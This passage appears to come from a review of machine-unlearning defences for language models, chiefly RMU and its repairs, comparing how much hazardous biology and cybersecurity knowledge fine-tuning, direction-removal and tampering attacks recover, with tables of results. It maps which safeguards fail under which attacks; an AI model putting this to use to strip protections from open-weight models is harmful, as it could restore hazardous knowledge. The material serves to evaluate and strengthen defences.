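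A score near 25% on the full test is therefore lower than ignorance alone would produce. An RMU model at that level has probably lost both its knowledge of hazardous topics and the ability to make sensible guesses about them. This makes recovery harder to interpret, because an attack that raises an RMU model from 26% to 40% may have restored only the ability to guess. A rise to 57% looks more like recovered knowledge, but Llama-3-8B may guess better than these filtered models do, and the best of the three models in the options-only test scored 54.7% without seeing the questions. Testing attacked RMU models on the 868 harder items would help to distinguish recovered knowledge from guessing, and would take very little effort.

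### When attackers search for the best settings

An attacker can also try many settings and keep the best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) did this for 21 open models and nine attacks, with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. It counted a trial only if the model's score on a harder version of MMLU fell by no more than 10%. The models included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by circuit breaking, LAT and TAR, each released by the defence's inventors. The best attack raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

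The protected models had learned to refuse harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether unlearning removes knowledge. It does suggest that inventors test such defences too gently. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in outside tests the best defences withstood several hundred.

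TAR is a useful comparison because it trains directly against fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes each training step as simulating several steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack, measuring how harmful the model has become, and adjusting the original weights to lower that figure. In the test by Che and colleagues, only TAR kept accuracy below 50% after tampering, but its MT-Bench score of 1.2 means the model could barely write. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is expensive and difficult to get right.

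### Which fix has faced which test

The next table lists the main fixes and the strongest attack reported on each. "Untested" means no published test appears to exist. Percentages are recovery fractions on biology unless marked otherwise.

| Fix | Strongest reported attack and its budget | Result | Who ran it | Direction removal | Relearning | Attack designed for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
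| Plain RMU, for comparison | Removing a direction at each layer, no training | 101% | Łucki and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Adaptive RMU | Removing a direction at each layer, no training | 101% | A team including its authors | Tested | Tested | Untested |
| RMU with noise in the retain term (RNA) | Removing a direction at each layer, no training | 85% | Its authors | Tested | Tested | Untested |
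| SRMU | None | – | – | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| RMU with MCU | Retraining on 80% of the facts, 100 passes | 87% (cybersecurity) | Xiao and colleagues, its authors | Untested | Tested | Untested |
| RMU-LAT | Best of six tampering attacks, up to 400 texts and 50 steps | 84% | Che and colleagues | Untested | Tested | Untested |
| Layered RMU | Retraining on the text of one fold | 28% to 53% accuracy on the other fold | Its authors | Untested | Tested | In part, by attacking the folds in every order |
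| RMU with SAM | One pass over 60 forget-set texts | About 86% | Its authors | Untested | Tested | Untested |
| RMU with UMU | Training on the forgotten material | Less recovery than RMU | Its authors | Untested | Tested | Untested |
| RMU distilled into a fresh network | 500 steps, up to 8 million tokens, ten learning rates | Slower relearning than RMU | Its authors | Untested | Tested | Untested |
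| RMU with UNDO | Eight settings, several learning rates, four seeds | Slower relearning than RMU | Its authors | Untested | Tested | Untested |

Of the fixes in the table, only RMU-LAT has been tested against a recovery attack by a team with no apparent stake in it, in the benchmark by Fan and colleagues. The closest comparable test of Adaptive RMU is in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, which measured scores before any attack. Adaptive RMU lowered average WMDP accuracy only from 54.7% to 43.5% when the retain set came from the same field as the forget set.

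The gaps in the direction-removal column matter most, because both repairs tested this way lost at least 85% of their effect, and most of the untested ones still use RMU's fixed vector. The suite by Che and colleagues also omits the test, although Bilal Chughtai, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote the 2024 note that introduced it for RMU.

The last column matters because attackers can learn what to look for from a published defence, as Łucki and colleagues showed for RMU with their adapted prompt search. Nobody has yet published a comparable attempt against most of the fixes.

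### Why the published scores can't be ranked

The lowest number in the results column does not necessarily belong to the strongest fix, as the next table shows. It lists what five papers recovered from plain RMU by fine-tuning or other tampering, so any differences come from the tests and from how each team set RMU up.

| Source | Base model | Attack | Biology accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
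| Sheshadri and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Two texts, up to 20 steps | 32% → 50% | 60% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 80% of the facts, 100 passes | 27% → 50% | 62% |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best of six tampering attacks | 26% → 57% | 70% |
| The SAM study | Zephyr-7B | 20 texts, one pass | 34% → 61% | About 89% |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Five texts | 30% → 62% | 94% |

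The same method regained between 60% and 94% of its lost accuracy, a 34-point range that is larger than the benefit reported for most of the repairs. In the papers that proposed them, LAT lowered RMU's recovery fraction on biology by 12 points, SAM by about 10 and MCU by 4. RMU-LAT recovered 48% in its first test, while RMU with SAM recovered 79% after training on 20 texts. Most of that difference was already present between the plain RMU models in the two papers, so comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate LAT's advantage.

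The size of the attack doesn't explain the range of results. Training on five texts recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than making 100 passes over hundreds of facts, partly because Xiao and colleagues tested the model on facts that the attacker had not trained on. They also scored the model by the average probability it gave to the correct option, whereas the other studies counted correct answers. Learning rates and starting scores matter too.

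Even the ranking of two methods can differ between studies. RMU looked weaker than gradient difference in the SAM study, where Zephyr models recovered to 61% after RMU and 55% after gradient difference, but stronger in the test by Che and colleagues, where the corresponding Llama models recovered to 57% and 67%. The safest comparison is between a repaired model and a plain RMU model that the same team trained and attacked in the same way, preferably with equal scores before the attack.
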